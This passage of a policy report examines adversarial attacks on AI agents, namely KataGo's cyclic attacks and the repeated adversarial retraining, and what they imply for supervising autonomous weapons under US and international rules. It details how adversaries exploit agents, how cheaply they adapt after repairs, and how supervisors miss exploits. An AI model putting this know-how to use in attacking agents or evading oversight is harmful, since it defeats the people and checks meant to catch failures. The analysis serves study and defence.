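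The KataGo project began switching its main training run to transformers in August 2026 because they were stronger and more efficient. The project hasn't reported any tests against cyclic attacks in its updates, and the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that the change alone will prevent these attacks.

A second agent might check a decision in a fraction of a second, but a human supervisor then has to resolve each disagreement between the agents. If they often disagree for harmless reasons, the supervisor will have little time for the disagreements that matter.

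### Letting people back into the decision

With variable autonomy, the amount a machine may do without approval changes during an operation. A gun might fire without approval during a mass attack and go back to requesting it when fewer drones are coming. It could also start requesting approval when a monitor raises an alarm or another crew reports decoys. The crew would then give up speed only when they had a reason to be suspicious.

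People need help to take over in the middle of a fight. At the fuel depot, the operator's display should show where the gun had aimed over the past minute as well as its next target, because the next target alone would not reveal the pattern. The gun could keep firing at anything very close to the depot while the operator looked at targets farther away. If the operator then turned the gun towards the slow drone, it should stay on that drone until the operator released it.

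Variable autonomy could help with exploits that last tens of seconds or longer, because there is time to hand control to a human. The X-62A's automatic handover to its pilot suggests that this can work, but no enemy was trying to trigger it. In combat, an enemy could use feints to make the guns wait for approval, then launch the real attack.

### Noticing a run of losses

People can suspect an exploit from the results of several engagements, even if they don't understand how it works. Suppose an agent normally loses one engagement in 100. It would lose two or more out of five by chance only about once in 1,000 sets of five. If an exploit makes it lose 80% of the time, it would almost certainly lose at least two of five. A commander who withdrew the agent after the second loss would therefore rarely withdraw one that was performing normally.

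Exploits are harder to detect from losses if the agent often loses anyway. An agent that normally loses 40% of its engagements would lose at least four out of five engagements about 9% of the time by chance. An enemy could also hide an exploit among ordinary losses by using it only occasionally. Some exploits don't produce an obvious loss, such as one that hides a missile launcher from software searching aerial images.

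Withdrawing an agent doesn't slow down the engagement in which the exploit first appears, but it can't recover what the agent has already lost, so it works best against exploits that an enemy needs to repeat. It also depends on weapons recording what happened and getting the recording home, which a drone that crashes behind enemy lines may not do. A good recording can help engineers repair the agent.

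### What happened when researchers repaired KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing it in December 2022. He started about 0.08% of its practice games from handwritten positions containing the cyclic attack, and later raised that share as players found more variants. By May 2023, a retrained version using no search won 94% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

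Tseng and colleagues report that this kind of retraining eventually cut the original adversary's win rate to zero. When they then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo, its win rate rose to 92%, and this extra training took only 8% as much computing power as the defence. They don't say how many visits KataGo used in those games. When it used 4,096 or more, the adapted cyclic attacks won at most 75% of games.

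The researchers also tried repairing KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained it against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary to beat the new version. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest against itself. With enough search, each new version usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but new attacks kept succeeding.

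| Repaired program | New attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Next adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Next adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
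| After nine rounds | Adversary that exposes its own stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary that exposes its own stones | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary that starts by passing | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary that starts by passing | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The repairs had some effect, since two of the new attacks almost stopped working when the program searched eight times as many positions per move. But a weapon may not have time for the extra search, and the next adversary in the series still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

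The repairs also seem to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original program beat the version that had been through all nine rounds in 66% of games. If a military repaired an agent this way, the agent might resist known exploits better but do worse in ordinary fights.

An enemy might not need a computer to use a new exploit in the field. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, recounts that Pelrine learnt one of the later cyclic attacks and beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third try. The gift attack was harder to copy. Pelrine beat KataGo with it at one visit, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

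Repairs to agents in other games have also been fragile. Peng and colleagues trained bystanders to disrupt agents in StarCraft II, and also retrained those agents against three fixed bystanders. Even an agent prepared for a particular number of bystanders becomes vulnerable again if the attacker retrains the bystanders and changes their number.

### Who adapts faster?

The low percentages in the table understate how much computing power the attacks took relative to repair. Each is a share of all the computing power used to train the program, including years of ordinary practice. The nine rounds themselves took about 6,600 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. The adversary that exposes its own stones took about 1,400, which is 5% of the program's total training but about 21% of the nine rounds.

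Even so, 1,400 GPU-days is only about two weeks on 100 GPUs, if the work divides perfectly. The adversary was already winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, or about five days on the same GPUs. But an enemy would also need a working copy of the agent and a good simulation of combat, which is much harder to build than one of Go.

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to train adversaries to find attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. If someone recognises and records a real enemy attack, the defender gets an example without that search.

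How much of the time a weapon is vulnerable depends on how quickly the enemy finds exploits and how quickly the defender fixes them. Suppose the enemy finds a new exploit every 30 days, and the defender takes 10 days to notice it, develop a fix and install it. The weapon is then vulnerable a third of the time. If the defender takes 30 days, the weapon is always vulnerable. An enemy that has saved several exploits can also switch to another on the day the defender installs the first fix.

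Tseng and colleagues suggest training the program on a much wider variety of attacks, or updating it while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. The second idea would make a captured copy less useful to an enemy, because the weapons in the field would keep changing. But each update could introduce a new blind spot, and testing for one takes time. Updates also have to reach every weapon, and one still waiting could be vulnerable to both old and new exploits, since later adversaries in the nine-round experiment usually beat earlier versions of KataGo too.

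## What do military rules require of the supervisor?

Until engineers have repaired an exploited agent, its owner depends on the people around it. A rule can make one of those people responsible for what the weapon does, or it can require someone who can notice and stop an exploit. A commander who switches on the gun at the fuel depot and goes to bed is responsible for what it does overnight, but can't notice or stop an exploit while asleep.

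### US policy does not require a human in the loop

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The present version replaced one from 2012 and took effect on 25 January 2023. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still described it as current policy in April 2026. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

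The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It sets no minimum level of judgment and doesn't say that the judgment must come just before each shot. Officials who review a new weapon check that people can exercise judgment when planning its use as well as when using it. A commander might therefore decide where, when and against what a weapon may fire, then leave it to choose its own targets. The directive also sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved, which would be pointless if every engagement needed a person's consent.

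Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the 2012 wording without clarifying it. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a slow patrol and a ship under missile attack need different kinds of supervision. But nobody can tell from the word "appropriate" whether a supervisor should have ten minutes to object, ten seconds or no chance.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and four groups of weapons don't need it:

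- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected and have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft from sudden or mass attacks, and fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

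The gun at the fuel depot would probably belong to the second group if it had a human on the loop and people worked at the depot. It would then not need the senior review, but it would still have to meet the directive's other requirements.

One requirement comes close to demanding a person who can stop an exploited weapon. By definition, the operator of an "operator-supervised" weapon must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. But the exemption for these weapons covers the defence of ships against missiles, where an override may come too late. The definition also concerns what the design allows, so a working stop button could satisfy it even if the operator cannot tell when to press it.

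### Adaptive enemies and ordinary displays

The directive is more specific about enemies than about supervisors. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions, so a failure caused by an adversarial policy counts. Separate provisions cover tampering and hacking, and the armed services must design AI to withstand adversarial attacks.

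How much protection this gives depends on how testers interpret "adaptive". They could try a list of known tricks or train an adversary against a fixed copy of the agent, as researchers did with KataGo. The second is much more likely to reveal an unknown blind spot, but the directive doesn't specifically require it.

The directive's account of failure also fits some exploits better than others. Minimising failures means reducing "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. An unintended engagement is one against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to attack. At the fuel depot, the gun fires at enemy drones, as its crew intends, so none of its shots is an unintended engagement. The mission would still fail if the fuel were lost, but a reviewer who looked only for wrong targets would miss the problem.

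The directive requires a display that trained operators can readily understand and that gives clear feedback on the weapon's status, for example by showing which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. It also requires clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These features help operators carry out an override, but are less help in recognising an exploit. A display of KataGo's status would have shown nothing wrong for most of the cyclic attack.

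The directive's training rules come closest to addressing whether supervisors can recognize an exploit. The services must certify that operators are trained and periodically review whether they understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including limits that an enemy's actions might expose. Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that its displays and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. These officials could insist on tests in which supervisors face exploits they haven't been told about, but the directive sets no pass mark for catching exploits and no limit on false overrides.

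Some provisions help when the supervisor misses the exploit. One sets a limit in advance by requiring a weapon to stop or ask for more input if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The approval process could slow such a repair. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, or the countermeasures its owners expect, have changed so much that the original approval no longer covers them. A small patch might not require a new review, but a retrained agent could. A review might catch a blind spot that the retraining introduced, but the enemy could keep using the old exploit during the review.

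Responsibility for supervision is also spread across the department. The services design the weapons and train the operators, while the commanders in charge of operations decide how to use them. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, and an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A single command might more easily warn every crew about a new exploit, but reorganisation alone won't give crews more time or better evidence.

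### What governments agreed in Geneva

International rules are at an earlier stage. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible future agreement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the elements a few days later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure that forces comply with the law of armed conflict, and some explanation of how people exercise that control and judgment.

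On 21 November, the member countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The expert group's draft was fairly detailed before its final week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four components of human control and judgment in it:

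1. A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
2. Commanders restrict its use, for example by type of target, time, area or number of engagements.
3. Only a person can change its targets and mission.
4. People can deactivate or neutralise it.

The first component makes people responsible, the fourth lets them stop the weapon, and the second limits the damage if they don't. None of the four requires a person who can tell that an enemy is exploiting the agent. Other parts of the draft might have helped with that. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) noted that they called for weapons to be predictable and explainable, and for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC urged governments not to lose the detail on human control.

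The final text left out some of the earlier detail. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France said the final text lacked limits on a weapon changing its own mission settings, and that experts still had to work out the technical side of testing. France did not list the ability to deactivate a weapon among the missing points.

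The remaining text leaves governments a lot of room for interpretation. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". On the expert group's last day, Turkey said for the record that it didn't read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a separate United Nations transcript. On that reading, a commander could set a drone's mission in advance and send it beyond radio contact. Someone would be responsible for the drone, but nobody could intervene if an enemy exploited it.

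### Where the main powers stand

Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations in November.

The United States praised the expert group's work on human judgment and asked for more time to settle how existing law applies and when modified weapons need a new review. It had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

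Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules but failed to get consensus. Austria argued that another round of discussion wouldn't settle the remaining disputes and that countries needed a common standard instead of many national interpretations.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To show what could go wrong with other targets, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. These restrictions could reduce the harm an exploited agent does to civilians even if no supervisor notices the exploit. They would help little at the fuel depot, because the gun there already fires only at military drones.

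### A legal minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a firmer requirement that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The group says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It cites a laboratory study of drivers and a report on identifying friend and foe in combat. It calls five seconds a minimum that doesn't guarantee good decisions, and says that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

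A gun that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects has a human on the loop, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to fire. ARI appears to want more, because it says its proposal would make semi-autonomous operation the norm and full autonomy an exception that commanders must justify. A law would have to specify what happens if nobody responds within the five seconds.

Five seconds may be enough to reject an obviously wrong target, such as a friendly drone clearly visible on camera. It is probably too short to work out that an enemy is baiting the gun, since an override without an alarm might take 10 to 15 seconds. ARI itself says that an operator with ten seconds or less can't properly assess a machine's recommendation and override it, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum.

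The rule also applies to each engagement separately, so the operator at the fuel depot could spend five seconds checking each sprinting drone and never look at the slow one.

ARI argues that human-on-the-loop supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because people trust the machine too much and have too little time. Its main example is the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003. The first, the shooting down of a British Tornado, is a problem for ARI's proposed remedy because the crew was in the loop and chose to fire. ARI says the crew had less than ten seconds, but it had about a minute, far more than the proposed law would guarantee. The second incident does support ARI's argument, because the launcher fired when nobody meant it to.

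The group's second proposal might do more to help a crew recognize when its weapon is being exploited. Before awarding a contract, the military would need a document describing the AI's training data, the conditions in which testers had found it reliable, its known failures and the uses it was unsuited for. A crew could use this document to learn what to watch for. But a document written for KataGo in 2020 would not have mentioned the cyclic attack, because nobody had found it yet. An enemy who obtained such a document would also learn which weaknesses to try first.

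### The case against a fixed requirement

Opponents of a fixed minimum wait can object that incoming weapons keep moving during it. In five seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres, and a missile at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres. If 20 drones attack and the operator has to consider them one after another, the waits add up to 100 seconds. If the waits overlap, the delay is only five seconds, but the operator has to judge all 20 targets at once.

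ARI's exemption for urgent defence would remove the worst of these delays. A drone that has lost its radio link is a harder case, because its supervisor can't reply however long it waits. ARI concedes that this is the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also points out that such a drone has no human fail-safe if its agent makes a mistake. The waiver leaves that choice to commanders. If they waived the minimum whenever they expected jamming, the rule would often not apply in the fights where an enemy was most likely to try an exploit.

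A fixed requirement can also give false assurance. An operator who approves everything after exactly five seconds has complied with the law, and the records will list a person's authorisation for every shot. Commanders might then see less need for red teams or limits on ammunition. Hill and Gerras's prediction that overloaded staff will approve recommendations in bundles would still apply, since a legal minimum doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

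These objections are stronger against relying on a time limit alone than against having one. On a slow patrol, a five-second wait does almost no harm and might occasionally save a friendly vehicle. A statute would be harder to set aside than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive by itself. A law aimed more directly at exploits could require the military to test supervisors against tricks they hadn't seen, and to report how many tricks the supervisors caught and how often they wrongly overrode the agent.

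ARI's minimum is a proposal to Congress, not law. The three major frontier AI proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026 are not law either, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so they mainly concern the companies that build AI rather than the crews that supervise weapons.
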